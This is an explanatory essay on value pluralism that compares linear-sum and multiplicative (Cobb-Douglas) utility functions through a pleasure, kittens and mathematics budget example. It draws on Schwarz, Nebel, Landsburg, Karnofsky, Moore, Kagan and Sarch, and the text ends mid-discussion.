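# Adding or Multiplying Values: When a Utility Function Settles on One Good and When It Keeps Many

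## The question and the terms it needs

Value pluralism is the view that more than one thing is good for its own sake. Common candidates include pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and freedom. Time and money spent on one of these goods can't be spent on the others, so a pluralist needs some way to weigh a little more of one against a little less of another. One simple way is to give each good a fixed weight and add them up. Another is to multiply them. The choice matters because a person who adds will generally spend everything on a single good, while a person who multiplies will keep some of each.

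A commenter in *Utility maximization and complex values*, a discussion on the rationality forum LessWrong, gave the example of someone who values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge. A kitten costs $1, a unit of pleasure $10 and a unit of mathematical knowledge $20. How should this person divide a limited amount of money among them?

### The worry about maximising

A self-described layman began the discussion by asking, "Does expected utility maximization destroy complex values?" Utility here is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Maximising utility means choosing whatever brings the highest number.

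"Complex values" is the forum's shorthand for the idea that what people care about does not reduce to one simple thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, states it as a thesis about artificial intelligence, that no short program could specify goals humans would find acceptable. In support, he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

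An item can be dropped from such a list if it matters only as a means to another. To test whether freedom matters only because free people are happier, Yudkowsky asks what someone with great power would do if they cared about happiness alone. Giving people a little more freedom might make them slightly happier, but it would be far more effective to make a large number of brains and set each to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Anyone who finds that outcome poor must value freedom separately. In an earlier post, *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky complained of people who believe they have found the one great moral principle from which all other values derive. If they were right, there would be nothing to combine, and so no choice between adding and multiplying.

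The layman's argument ran roughly as follows. A maximiser compares options only by how much utility they bring, so it makes no difference which good a unit of utility came from. If one good yields more utility per dollar than any other, every dollar does the most when spent on that good, and the person's many values give way, in practice, to one. The poster considered reassigning the utilities so that that good no longer yields the most, or discounting it, but thought that both led to inconsistency. The motivating case was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain to produce pleasant sensations, which might prove much cheaper than the achievements that normally bring them.

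This argument has a gap. One unit of utility is as good as another, but, as the commenter with the kittens pointed out, the utility a person gets from one more unit of a *good* can depend on how much of it they already have. The worry rests on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of the goods with fixed weights, in which case the person does buy kittens forever. If utility is a product of the goods, the conclusion fails even though the person maximises just as strictly, so the narrowing comes from adding at fixed weights.

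Others in the discussion made the same point by explaining what "utility" means. One wrote that utilities keep track of how well an outcome fulfils someone's values, and that nobody's goal is to collect the points. A separate LessWrong post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, explains that a person may base utilities on any properties of the future, such as how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream, and still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. This answers the layman, since consistency does not require anyone to care about only one thing. But it does not favour the product either, because a person who cares only about kittens can also be consistent.

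One participant asked why a utility function should be a product any more than a sum, and why it should be mathematically elegant when nothing else about human beings is. The reply was that a product is one way to make several values all continue to matter. Another comment made the much stronger claim that a product is the *only* possible form under a particular condition. That claim needs a proof.

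### Goods, costs and the two formulas

A **good** is anything that someone values for its own sake and that comes in larger or smaller amounts. Money is not a good here, because the person in the example wants it only for what it buys. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "terminal" utility functions, which describe ultimate values, from "proximal" ones, which describe preferences over particular actions or states. This report is about terminal functions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar distinction in his chapter *Separability*. If all you ultimately care about is being rich and being famous, then all possible worlds in which you are both are equally desirable to you, whatever else happens in them. Schwarz calls an agent's utility function restricted to these ultimate concerns a "value function". Likewise, if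 pleasure, kittens and mathematics are all that the person in the example ultimately values, then two outcomes with the same amounts of all three are equally good for that person.

A **utility function** is a rule that gives each combination of goods one number, with higher numbers for better combinations. Three separate amounts are not enough to determine which of two combinations is better when one has more kittens and the other more mathematics. The rule need not be a simple formula. The LessWrong thread describes someone who is unhappy with many paper clips and no staples, just as unhappy with many staples and no paper clips, and very happy with plenty of both. A utility function for that person can assign 0 to each of the first two outcomes and 1 to the last. Sums and products are two of a very large number of families of utility functions, and simplicity alone is not enough reason to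 choose either.

**Cost** is the amount of resources that a unit of a good uses up, and the **budget** is the total available. The person in the example doesn't dislike spending. A unit of mathematics is expensive only because it uses up money that would have bought 20 kittens. One reply in the thread misreads this role of cost when it tries to explain away the layman's problem by saying that anyone who cares about costs already counts cheapness among their values.

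Suppose the budget is $120, and write *p*, *k* and *m* for the amounts of pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge. The person can then afford any combination for which

10*p* + *k* + 20*m* ≤ 120.

The commenter's first formula is a **linear sum**, in which each good's amount is multiplied by a fixed weight and the results are added:

U = 100*p* + 50*k* + 25*m*.

The second is a **weighted product**, in which each amount is raised to a fixed power and the results are multiplied:

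U = *p*³ × *k*² × *m*.

Economists call this second form the Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents 3, 2 and 1 act like the weights in the sum, so a larger exponent gives a good more influence on the total. The linear sum belongs to a wider family, the **additive functions**, which add up one function per good. Each of those functions can be curved, but in a linear sum they are all straight lines. People often say "additive" when they mean "linear", which causes a good deal of confusion about this subject.

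The two formulas can disagree about which of two purchases is better. Here are two ways to spend the $120.

| Purchase | Pleasure | Kittens | Mathematics | Linear sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 3 | 1,475 | 76,800 |
| B | 1 | 90 | 1 | 4,625 | 8,100 |

Purchase B is better by the sum, and purchase A is better by the product. The values can be compared only within a column because the two formulas use unrelated scales, so it doesn't matter that 76,800 is larger than 4,625.

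The **marginal value** of a good is the utility gained from one more small unit of it, with the other goods held fixed. For the linear sum, this is the good's weight, so one more kitten adds 50 to purchase A, purchase B, or any other combination. For the product, one more kitten adds 7,872 to purchase A but only 181 to purchase B, which already has 90 kittens and very little of anything else. The marginal value of a kitten under the product depends both on how many kittens there are and on how much pleasure and mathematics there is. These are two different kinds of dependence, and it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

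### Rankings and lotteries

Some utility functions only rank outcomes. When all the outcomes are certain, as they are for a buyer who knows the prices and what the money will bring, it matters which combination has the higher utility but not by how much. Squaring all the utilities (if they are positive) or taking their square roots would leave every choice the same. In the kitten example, too, the outcomes are certain and only the ranking matters. The layman asked about *expected* utility, but the worry about a single good taking over arises even when nothing is uncertain.

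When outcomes are uncertain, a utility function has to do more than rank them. A **lottery** is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. In a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, everyone may agree that saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one, and that saving one is better than saving none, but this ranking does not settle which option to take. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* reported that the gamble seemed clearly right on slow reflection, because it amounted to saving ten. That reasoning uses a scale on which 1,000 lives count exactly 1,000 times as much as one.

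When do such numbers exist? The usual answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which, as LessWrong's reference page *Utility Functions* puts it, establishes when a utility function can represent someone's preferences. The theorem has four conditions:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
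- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

That function is unique except for its unit and its starting point. Multiplying every utility by 10, or adding 1,000 to each, changes no choice among lotteries. *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong post, compares this with time and position, which also need a unit and a starting point before we can assign numbers. Squaring every utility can change choices, because it stretches some gaps between utilities more than others, and the relative size of the gaps determines which gambles are worth taking.

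The weighted product shows how much this can matter. Take the sixth root of every utility, which turns the formula into

U = *p*^(1/2) × *k*^(1/3) × *m*^(1/6).

Both versions rank all guaranteed combinations identically, so two people who used them would spend any budget in the same way. Suppose kittens are fixed at 10 and mathematics at 1, and each person must choose between two guaranteed units of pleasure and a coin toss that gives either one unit or three. In the original version, the guaranteed option has a utility of 800, while the coin toss gives 100 or 2,700, an average of 1,400, so the first person prefers the coin toss. In the sixth-root version, the guaranteed option has a utility of about 3.05 and the coin toss averages about 2.94, so the second person prefers the guaranteed option. The first person would accept the gamble if the chance of getting three units were above about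 27 per cent, while the second would require a chance above about 57 per cent.

We therefore cannot tell these two people apart by how they shop. If someone defends multiplying values because it keeps several goods in the budget, they have given a reason for a ranking but not yet for any attitude to risk. A condition on choices among lotteries can restrict the formula much more than any number of observed purchases at known prices.

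All of this describes an idealised chooser. According to the same LessWrong reference page, people seem to calculate gains and losses separately, so their choices do not fit any utility function well. This is a fair objection to either formula as a description of how people choose. It is less damaging to a formula proposed as a standard for weighing several goods after reflection, and the debate over adding or multiplying is mostly about standards of this kind.

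### One evaluator, and what diversity means

The question is how one evaluator should combine several values. How a group should combine its members' preferences is a separate question, although sums and products appear there too. Utilitarians add people's utilities together, and John Nash's theory of bargaining multiplies the parties' gains. In a group, each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so their preferences alone don't determine how many of one person's units equal one of another's. A single evaluator doesn't have this problem, because their own willingness to give up kittens for mathematics sets the rate of exchange. Whether the evaluator is judging their own life, many people's lives, or a whole possible future, there is one ranking to construct.

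Finally, **diversity** means a positive amount of every listed good. Purchase B above is diverse because it includes 90 kittens and one unit each of pleasure and mathematics. Spending the same $120 on 110 kittens and one unit of pleasure would not be diverse, because it includes no mathematics. Diversity does not require equal amounts or equal spending, and variety within a single good, such as kittens of many colours, does not count towards it.

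**Specialisation** here means spending all one's resources on one good, so that the final outcome contains nothing else of value. It does not refer to how people earn their living. The layman in the LessWrong thread cited companies, which pursue profit and mostly make a narrow range of products, as evidence that maximising leads to simple values. Another participant answered that a specialised producer trades its surplus for the things it does not make. Similarly, a mathematician who does only mathematics all day may still keep kittens at home.

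Whether an outcome counts as diverse depends on how we list the goods. If kittens count as one good, a single kitten of any kind is enough. If tabbies and tortoiseshells are listed separately, diversity requires one of each, and a utility function that multiplies the values of all the listed goods would give zero to a world that had every good thing except tortoiseshells.

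## The case for adding values, and why fixed weights buy only one good

The case for adding values also depends on how we list the goods. In *Is value additive?*, a post on his blog, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that adding seems to give wrong answers only when the list is incomplete. A good thing is good because of its good features, which outweigh any bad ones. Schwarz proposes that this weighing is always addition, so a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. He admits that this view seems to be unpopular in both ethics and economics.

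### Goodness as a sum of features

The proposal applies only to what Schwarz calls ultimate bearers of value, the things that someone values for their own sake. If a person's ultimate goals are to be rich and to be famous, then being both is highly desirable because it has two good features, and listing it as a third goal would count each of them twice.

Schwarz pictures each ultimate bearer of value as a grid laid over all the ways the world could be. In the grid for wealth, every world where you own £1 is in one cell and every world where you own £2 is in another. In the grid for pain, the same worlds are grouped by how much pain you are in. If we combine the two grids, each cell specifies everything that matters, for instance that you feel no pain and own £10. The additive claim is that this cell's value is the value of feeling no pain plus the value of owning £10.

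Schwarz argues that the obvious counterexamples to adding values each leave out a feature that matters. He likes riding his bike and likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once, because he can't focus on either and he cares about being able to focus. Kant allegedly held that happiness is valuable in combination with virtue but not with vice, so the same happiness would improve one life and not another. Schwarz replies that Kant probably thought people should get what they deserve, and a vicious person who is happy does not.

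According to Schwarz, the case for adding features depends less on the arithmetic than on a condition called separability. If replacing one component of an outcome with another makes the outcome better, separability requires that the same replacement improve any other outcome, whatever else it contains. If a replacement improves some outcomes and worsens others, as replacing unhappiness with happiness does in Kant's example, we haven't yet found the right components. By a well-known result in measurement theory, separability and some technical assumptions guarantee an additive utility function. Other operations would also work if we changed the scales of the components. For example, taking the logarithm of the weighted product turns it into a sum of curved functions.

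One of the technical assumptions may fail. A commenter on the post pointed out that the result needs a kind of continuity. If two outcomes differ in one component, and a third outcome has a value between theirs, some version of that component should produce that value. Suppose that happiness and desert form a single component, as Schwarz's treatment of Kant suggests, and that the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people. The possible values might then fall into two separate ranges, with a gap between them that no amount of happiness could fill. Schwarz agreed that the assumption might fail here, but he wasn't sure this was a serious problem.

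None of this supports the linear sum in particular. Another commenter objected that people get less from each additional unit of a good. Schwarz answered that he had never claimed value is additive in ordinary quantities, and that the value of a component might be the logarithm of the amount. So someone can accept his whole argument and still think the five-hundredth kitten is worth much less than the first.

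### What a sum requires

We can add any numbers we like, but the total doesn't always stand for anything. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Jacob Nebel (2023) asks what would have to be true of well-being for a sum of it to exist. He is mainly concerned with adding the well-being of different people, but the requirements apply to other quantities too.

If two objects are each at 2°C, their temperatures don't in any sense add up to 4°C. The Celsius scale puts its zero at the freezing point of water, so the total of 4 is only the sum of how far each object is from freezing. Mass is different because zero grams means no mass. Nebel argues that a sum of well-being would likewise need a true zero, and that we can't create one by picking some level and calling it zero.

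Quantities like mass and length also come with a natural way of combining objects. Two rods laid end to end make a longer rod, and its length is the sum of theirs. Measurement theorists call this operation concatenation, and it corresponds to addition when five conditions hold:

- If one rod is at least as long as a second, and the second at least as long as a third, then the first is at least as long as the third.
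- We can compare any two rods.
- When we join three rods, it makes no difference to the length which two we join first.
- Joining the same rod to each of two others never changes which is longer (Independence).
- No rod is infinitely longer than another, so that enough copies of a small difference in length will outweigh any larger one (the Archimedean condition).

If well-being met these conditions, we would not have to choose a zero, because zero would be the value of whatever makes no difference when we add it to something else.

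Nebel first considers concatenating well-being by joining one stretch of a life to another, but Independence then looks doubtful. If someone works tirelessly to become an astronaut and later succeeds, many people would think the whole life worse if the early years were replaced with equally good years that had nothing to do with space. Many people also prefer a life that improves to one that declines, although Independence makes the order irrelevant. The Archimedean condition has the unwelcome implication that, for any wonderful life, however long, enough barely worthwhile stretches would make a better one. Nebel considers several other ways of concatenating and finds that all of them involve controversial claims about what is good. He concludes that philosophers can't take a sum of well-being for granted, though he doesn't rule one out.

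The person choosing between pleasure, kittens and mathematics needs less than this, because a linear sum can rank purchases without a true zero as long as the list of goods doesn't change. Suppose we moved the zero of the pleasure scale so that every amount of pleasure went up by 20 units. Every purchase would gain 2,000 units of utility, and the ranking would stay the same. Nebel makes a similar point about a fixed group of people, for whom it is enough to add up gains and losses. Not needing a true zero is an advantage, but the linear sum still needs a unit. Kittens can simply be counted, but someone has to explain what makes the step from one unit of pleasure to two the same size as the step from 59 to 60.

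### Counting interactions as features

The astronaut's life seems to be what the philosopher G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore still used a form of addition. Nebel explains that Moore took the value of a whole to be the sum of the values of its parts plus any value that comes from their combination. If a happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood is worse than the two parts suggest, we can add a third item with negative value, the fact that the life goes downhill. Schwarz likewise added a third item, focus, to cycling and music.

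This sometimes answers the objection. If Schwarz dislikes cycling to music because he can't focus, he should also dislike cycling while someone talks to him, and he should mind the music less on an exercise bike that needs no attention. The extra feature then explains more than the case that led us to add it, and we could find out that it was the wrong one by checking these predictions.

But the strategy works for any utility function. Suppose someone values pleasure and kittens only in combination, with utility *p* × *k*. We can give pleasure alone and kittens alone a value of 0, and treat having *p* units of pleasure together with *k* kittens as a third feature with a value of *p* × *k*. The total is then the sum of these three values. Schwarz accepts this consequence, writing that additivity is compatible with any assignment of value to outcomes, because in the last resort we can treat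 the whole combined grid as the only ultimate bearer of value. He sees additivity as a rule for thinking systematically about value, not a discovery about which things are good.

Nebel tries to extend the strategy. Following the philosopher Sven Danielsson, he suggests replacing each feature that arises from a combination with an equally good substitute that doesn't interact with anything. We can then concatenate the substitutes, and Independence becomes plausible. But suitable substitutes may not exist. If the most important goods in a life are relations between its parts, such as the course it takes over time, nothing that stands on its own may be equally good. In the extreme case, the basic bearers of value are complete possible worlds. Only one world can be actual, so there are never two of these values to add.

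Adding features is therefore a good reply to particular counterexamples when we have some other reason to believe in the feature. But it is too easy as a general defence of adding values. It would succeed whatever people valued, so it can't show how pleasure, kittens and mathematics combine.

### Spending $600 with fixed weights

The linear sum sets fixed rates of exchange between goods, and those rates could be wrong. With the weights of 100, 50 and 25 from the kitten example, one unit of pleasure is always worth two kittens or four units of mathematics. Because the rates are explicit, anyone who disagrees can say which weight to change.

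Suppose the budget is now $600 and the prices stay the same.

| Good | Weight | Price | Utility per dollar | Utility if the whole $600 goes on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 100 | $10 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Kittens | 50 | $1 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Mathematics | 25 | $20 | 1.25 | 750 |

The best purchase is 600 kittens, because moving a dollar from kittens to pleasure loses 50 units of utility and gains only 10.

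The general proof works in the same way. Suppose there are any number of goods, each with a fixed positive weight *w* and a fixed price *c*. A dollar spent on a good then buys *w*/*c* units of utility, however much the person has already spent on it or on anything else. Let good A have the highest ratio, and consider a plan that spends at least a dollar on some good B with a lower ratio. If we move that dollar from B to A, the total cost stays the same and utility changes by

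*w*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>,

which is positive. The original plan was therefore not the best. If the plan spends less than a dollar on B, we can move whatever it does spend. So a best plan never spends anything on a good whose ratio is below the highest, and if only one good has the highest ratio, it gets the whole budget.

A linear maximiser buys only the good that is cheapest per unit of value, which people sometimes shorten to "the cheapest good". That good need not have the lowest price. If the weight on kittens fell from 50 to 5, a kitten would still have the lowest price, but the person would spend everything on pleasure. If the weight on mathematics rose above 1,000, the person would buy only mathematics, which has the highest price of the three. Counting kittens by the dozen would not change what the person buys, since the weight and the price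 of a unit would both be 12 times as large.

If the price of a kitten rises to $2, $3 or $4, the person still spends the whole $600 on kittens and gets fewer of them. At $4.99 they buy about 120 kittens and no pleasure, but at $5.01 they buy 60 units of pleasure and no kittens. The two-cent rise reverses the entire purchase, although total utility hardly changes, from about 6,012 to 6,000. A kitten has half the weight of a unit of pleasure, so it is the better buy only while it costs less than half as much. The same calculation applies to the layman's worry about wireheading. With kittens at $1, this person would ignore a machine that produced pleasure for $2.01 a unit but would give up every kitten for one that produced it for $1.99.

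When a kitten costs exactly $5, the two goods tie, because each dollar buys 10 units of utility whether it goes on kittens or pleasure. 120 kittens, 60 units of pleasure, and 60 kittens with 30 units of pleasure all have a utility of 6,000. The linear sum then allows a mixture but doesn't favor one. Exact ties are also an unreliable source of diversity. *The one charity theorem*, an informal proof of a similar result about donations, points out that a tie for first place is overwhelmingly unlikely if the values contain a little noise.

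The proof assumes that the person can move money in small amounts. If the shop sold kittens only in litters of 400, at $400 a litter, the person would buy one litter and spend the other $200 on 20 units of pleasure. They would buy both goods only because $200 is too little for a second litter, and they would buy that litter instead of the pleasure as soon as they could afford it.

It also assumes the goods don't interact. Suppose pleasure and kittens improve each other, and we follow Schwarz's advice and count this as a further feature worth 10 × *p* × *k*. Utility is still a sum of features, but the best use of $600 at the original prices is now 28 units of pleasure and 320 kittens, which has a utility of 108,400. Spending everything on kittens still gives 30,000. The extra feature can't be bought separately, and how much of it a dollar buys depends on what else the person has. Specialisation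 therefore follows when the goods we pay for have fixed weights and fixed prices, not simply from adding up features in Schwarz's sense.

### What companies show

The layman pointed to companies' narrow product ranges on the assumption that companies come closer to maximising than people do. The poster suspected that the great variety of human values was mostly a result of culture, kept going by people who don't maximise anything, and asked whether anyone could imagine perfect maximisers playing World of Warcraft or saving frogs from cars.

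This is partly right. If a company sells at fixed market prices, its revenue is a linear sum of the quantities it sells, each weighted by its price. If its costs are also constant, the proof above applies and it should make only the most profitable product. But its owners don't ultimately value the output itself, and they can trade it for other things. One participant added that people and ants specialise too, apparently because they live in large communities.

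A breeder who raises 600 kittens could keep 100 and sell the other 500 at $1 each, earning enough to buy 30 units of pleasure and 10 units of mathematics. She would then have three goods despite producing only one. Whether she should make this trade depends on her utility function, which we can't infer from the fact that she breeds only kittens. If her utility were the linear sum above, she would keep all 600.

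Another comment in the thread was that simple values are easier to optimise for, so we should expect the best maximisers to have them. This could explain why the most effective organisations seem single-minded, even if maximising didn't make them so.

### One donor, one charity

The best-known argument for putting all one's money in one place is about charity. In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to a single charity. Someone who gives $100 to the aid organisation CARE instead of the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE is the better use of the money. Unless the first gift has changed the situation, the same judgement applies to the next $100. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need for exercise, so it makes sense to do something else afterwards, but a gift to CARE leaves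 the problem of starving children almost exactly as large as it was.

Landsburg offers a test for people who want to give to CARE today and to the cancer society tomorrow. Suppose he tells them he is giving $100 to CARE. They probably wouldn't decide that CARE had received its share and give to the cancer society instead. But if his $100 is no reason to switch, it is hard to see why their own $100 should be.

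The mathematical version looks at the total funds of three charities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and lets *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the value of the result. If a donor adds small amounts Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z*, then *U* increases by approximately

*U*<sub>x</sub>Δ*x* + *U*<sub>y</sub>Δ*y* + *U*<sub>z</sub>Δ*z*,

where *U*<sub>x</sub> is the marginal value of a dollar to the first charity, and so on. For a small enough gift, these marginal values act as fixed weights. The donor then faces the same problem as the person buying kittens, and should give everything to the charity with the highest marginal value.

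This does not require the function *U* to be linear. Suppose a donor wants to maximize the product of two charities' funds, which are $1,000,000 and $1,200,000. An extra dollar adds 1,200,000 to the product if it goes to the poorer charity and 1,000,000 if it goes to the richer one. With $100 to give, the donor adds 120,000,000 by giving it all to the poorer charity and about 110,000,000 by splitting it evenly. With $400,000, the donor should give the first $200,000 to the poorer charity, which makes the two equal, and divide the rest evenly. Landsburg's advice is therefore compatible with multiplying values. People who follow it give to one charity, but they may still value many things, including those that other people fund.

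Landsburg said that the gift should be small relative to the charities' existing funds. *On charities and linear utility*, a post on LessWrong, objects that what matters is whether the gift changes how much good the next dollar does, and gives two invented examples in which $100 is enough to do so. In one, a charity buys food for a hungry region and another delivers it. If their work is perfectly balanced, $100 to either does little, while $50 to each is useful. In the other, a charity is $50 short of the target at which a matching offer ends, and a second charity is normally 1.5 times as effective. The matched $50 does as much good as $100 normally would at the first charity, so the donor should give it $50 and then give $50 to the second. One reader suggested a simpler test, which the post's author accepted. Since the donor already has some estimate of how much good the second-best charity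 does, it is enough that the next dollar would still do more good at the best charity after the gift.

Such cases are probably less common than they seem. *The one charity theorem* discusses projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which receive no money unless pledges reach a threshold. A donor who could predict the total exactly might do best by giving two projects the small amounts they still need. Most donors don't know what others will give, so each further dollar makes success only slightly more likely, and the value of the gift changes smoothly with its size. *Philanthropic diversification*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the argument for giving to one charity fails for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities.

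Landsburg suspected that people usually split their donations for a different reason, which is that they enjoy being able to name ten charities they have supported. For someone with that aim, giving to ten charities may well be the best choice. A passage on Econlib (2008), partly inspired by Landsburg, suggests that this motive may not be so separate from helping, since even people who donate to feel better about themselves feel better only because they believe their gift improves the world. If so, a donor who accepted Landsburg's argument might get less satisfaction from giving to many charities.

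In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Holden Karnofsky debates himself about how to spend $1 billion. In his hypothetical figures, bednets prevent one child's death from malaria for every $2,000, while $15,000 gives one American student a much better education. The whole sum would prevent 500,000 deaths or improve about 67,000 educations. His utilitarian side argues that preventing a death does more good and costs less, so even with a budget this large, bednets should get every dollar as long as the cost stays at $2,000.

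Constant value is much more plausible for saving lives than for kittens. The hundredth banana of the week does less for a person than the first, as Karnofsky's utilitarian side points out, but each $2,000 spent on bednets saves a different child, and the last child has as much to lose as the first. Some people extend this reasoning to everyone who might live in the far future. Karnofsky's other side objects that it feels wrong to ignore the injustices around him, and that he has debts to people whom an unfair society has treated worse than him. His utilitarian side replies that this concerns the donor's feelings, not what the beneficiaries would want, but that is convincing only if helping people is all that matters. Someone who values justice for its own sake has a second good, and maximizing a linear sum still means buying only one of them. Karnofsky says he is conflicted about how one-dimensional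 his ethics should be.

### When costs rise

Even the utilitarian speaker in Karnofsky's dialogue doesn't want everyone to pay for bednets, because the cheapest opportunities would run out and the cost of preventing a death would rise. A donor with $1 billion can reasonably give it all to global health if the world spends $10 billion too little there, but the world's total spending should still be diverse.

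Rising costs have the same effect on the person with the kittens. The sum is still linear and the budget is still $600, but kittens now become harder to find. The first costs about $1, and the price rises by 4 cents with each one bought, reaching $5 at the hundredth. Pleasure still costs $10 a unit. A dollar buys more utility when spent on kittens up to the hundredth, and more when spent on pleasure after that. The person therefore buys 100 kittens at an average of $3 each, or $300 altogether, and spends the other $300 on 30 units of pleasure.

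| Plan | Kittens | Pleasure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on kittens | 150 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Everything on pleasure | 0 | 60 | 6,000 |
| $300 on each | 100 | 30 | 8,000 |

The weights are the same as before, and the person values the last kitten exactly as much as the first. They buy both kittens and pleasure only because the price of kittens rises as they buy more. If a breeder offered any number of kittens at $1 each, the person would go back to buying 600 kittens and no pleasure. A person with less than $300 would buy only kittens even at the rising price. No one buys any mathematics in these cases. They would start buying it only when the next kitten cost $40 and the next unit of pleasure cost $80, because a dollar spent on either would then bring no more utility than a dollar spent on mathematics.

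## The case for multiplying values, and why no good drops out

The buyer who faced rising prices kept two goods only because kittens became expensive. People who multiply values instead keep several goods because how much each one adds depends on how much there is of the others. Philosophers have argued for more than a century that goods interact in roughly this way. Most of their arguments are reasons to reject a simple sum, but few are reasons to prefer a product to the many other ways of combining values.

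### Moore's organic unities

Moore's organic unities came up earlier as an objection to adding up the values of the stretches of a life. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) credits Moore with making the relation between the value of a whole and the values of its parts a subject of inquiry, although Franz Brentano had discussed it before him.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore objects that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Two good things may make a whole immensely better than their sum, and things worth nothing separately may make a whole of great value. Moore even thinks that adding something bad to a good whole could improve it.

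His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. If nobody is aware of the object, it has comparatively little value, and most people think it has none. Awareness alone can't supply the missing value, because people are aware of dull things all the time and this is worth very little. But being aware of something beautiful is worth a great deal.

A product fits this pattern well. Suppose we rate beauty from 0 to 10, rate awareness 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and multiply the two. A masterpiece that nobody sees gets 0, a clear view of a blank wall gets 0, and a masterpiece that someone sees gets 10. But we could get the same three results by giving each part 0 on its own and adding a bonus of 10 when both are present. Moore also allows that the unseen masterpiece may have a little value, which the product doesn't. He gives a reason to reject the sum but proposes no formula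 to replace it.

Moore also distinguishes causal dependence from dependence in value, which are easy to confuse. Many organs of the body keep each other alive, but this implies nothing about their value. Similarly, a person who feels no pleasure may soon give up mathematics. A linear sum already counts that loss, since the person ends up with less mathematics. To support a product, we would have to show that the mathematics they still have improves their life less than it would if they felt pleasure. Everyday examples of goods that "need each other" often show only causal dependence.

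Someone can multiply values and still accept Moore's way of speaking about parts and wholes, though the two may seem to conflict. Moore insists that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. If a living arm has no value apart from a body, it has none as part of one, and all the value belongs to the body. On this view, a kitten doesn't become more valuable when its owner learns more mathematics. Instead, the owner's life as a whole gains more from having another kitten, and marginal value measures that gain.

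### Kagan on arguments that change one thing

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* links the appeal of adding to this method, because if factors add up, one that matters should make a difference whenever everything else stays the same. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised arguments that rely on this assumption.

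Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the criticism with an argument by James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself, and therefore can't make active euthanasia worse than passive. According to Kagan, arguments of this kind assume, without saying so, that values add.

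The argument could fail if, for example, the difference between killing and letting die mattered only when the agent acted out of mercy. It would then make no difference in the case of the two cousins but might make a large one in a hospital. The factors would interact, but we couldn't describe this by multiplying them. Multiplication could remove the difference between the two drownings only if another factor were zero, and then neither drowning would be bad at all.

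The warning applies to pleasure, kittens and mathematics. Suppose someone tested whether mathematics matters by giving some to a person who had 600 kittens and no pleasure. Under the weighted product, that person's utility would be zero before and after, so the experimenter would conclude that mathematics was worthless. Yet if someone had one unit of mathematics and some of both other goods, a second unit of mathematics would double their utility.

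Other interactions between goods are evidence against multiplying as well as adding. One example is the Kantian view that happiness is good only with virtue, which Brown takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A weighted product can't make happiness improve one life and worsen another, because when all the amounts are positive, more happiness always raises the total and the other goods affect only the size of the increase. Anyone who thinks that more of one good sometimes makes things worse needs a different formula.

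Brown replies to Kagan that such cases refute only "naive" addition, which takes the value of two facts together to be the sum of their separate values. This rule is absurd even without Kagan's cases. The fact that someone is happy and happy is just the fact that she is happy, so its value would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if the value is zero. The rule fails because facts overlap. The fact that a person is virtuous and the fact that she is happy both include the weaker fact that she is at least one of the two, and the naive rule counts this weaker fact twice. If we count it only once, addition is compatible with the Kantian view and with almost any other ranking of complete outcomes. Schwarz reached much the same conclusion with a different argument.

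However, Brown thinks that addition does have real consequences when the parts can exist on their own. Kittens can exist on their own, just as a pedal can exist without a bicycle, whereas nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. If we multiply, the four units of pleasure, 20 kittens and three units of mathematics in purchase A from the earlier table each have a value of zero on their own. Together they have a value of 76,800. This is an organic unity in Moore's sense, and anyone who multiplies has to defend it as a claim about what is good.

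### Happiness, success and a formula in between

Alexander Sarch's work is closer to this dispute because he compares formulas. In *Multi-Component Theories of Well-being and Their Structure* (2012), he argues that the simplest theory combining several components of well-being fails, and that a more complicated one, the Discount/Inflation Theory, is "particularly promising". In his dissertation, *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), he works out the details for two components, happiness and success in worthwhile projects.

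Sarch includes both enjoyment and achievement because a life with only one of them seems able to have some value. He imagines Bill, who wants nothing and has no projects, but enjoys a tingle in his feet whenever he walks across the room. Bill achieves nothing, yet it would be odd to call his life worthless for him. A person who achieved a great deal without ever enjoying anything would also have a life of some value.

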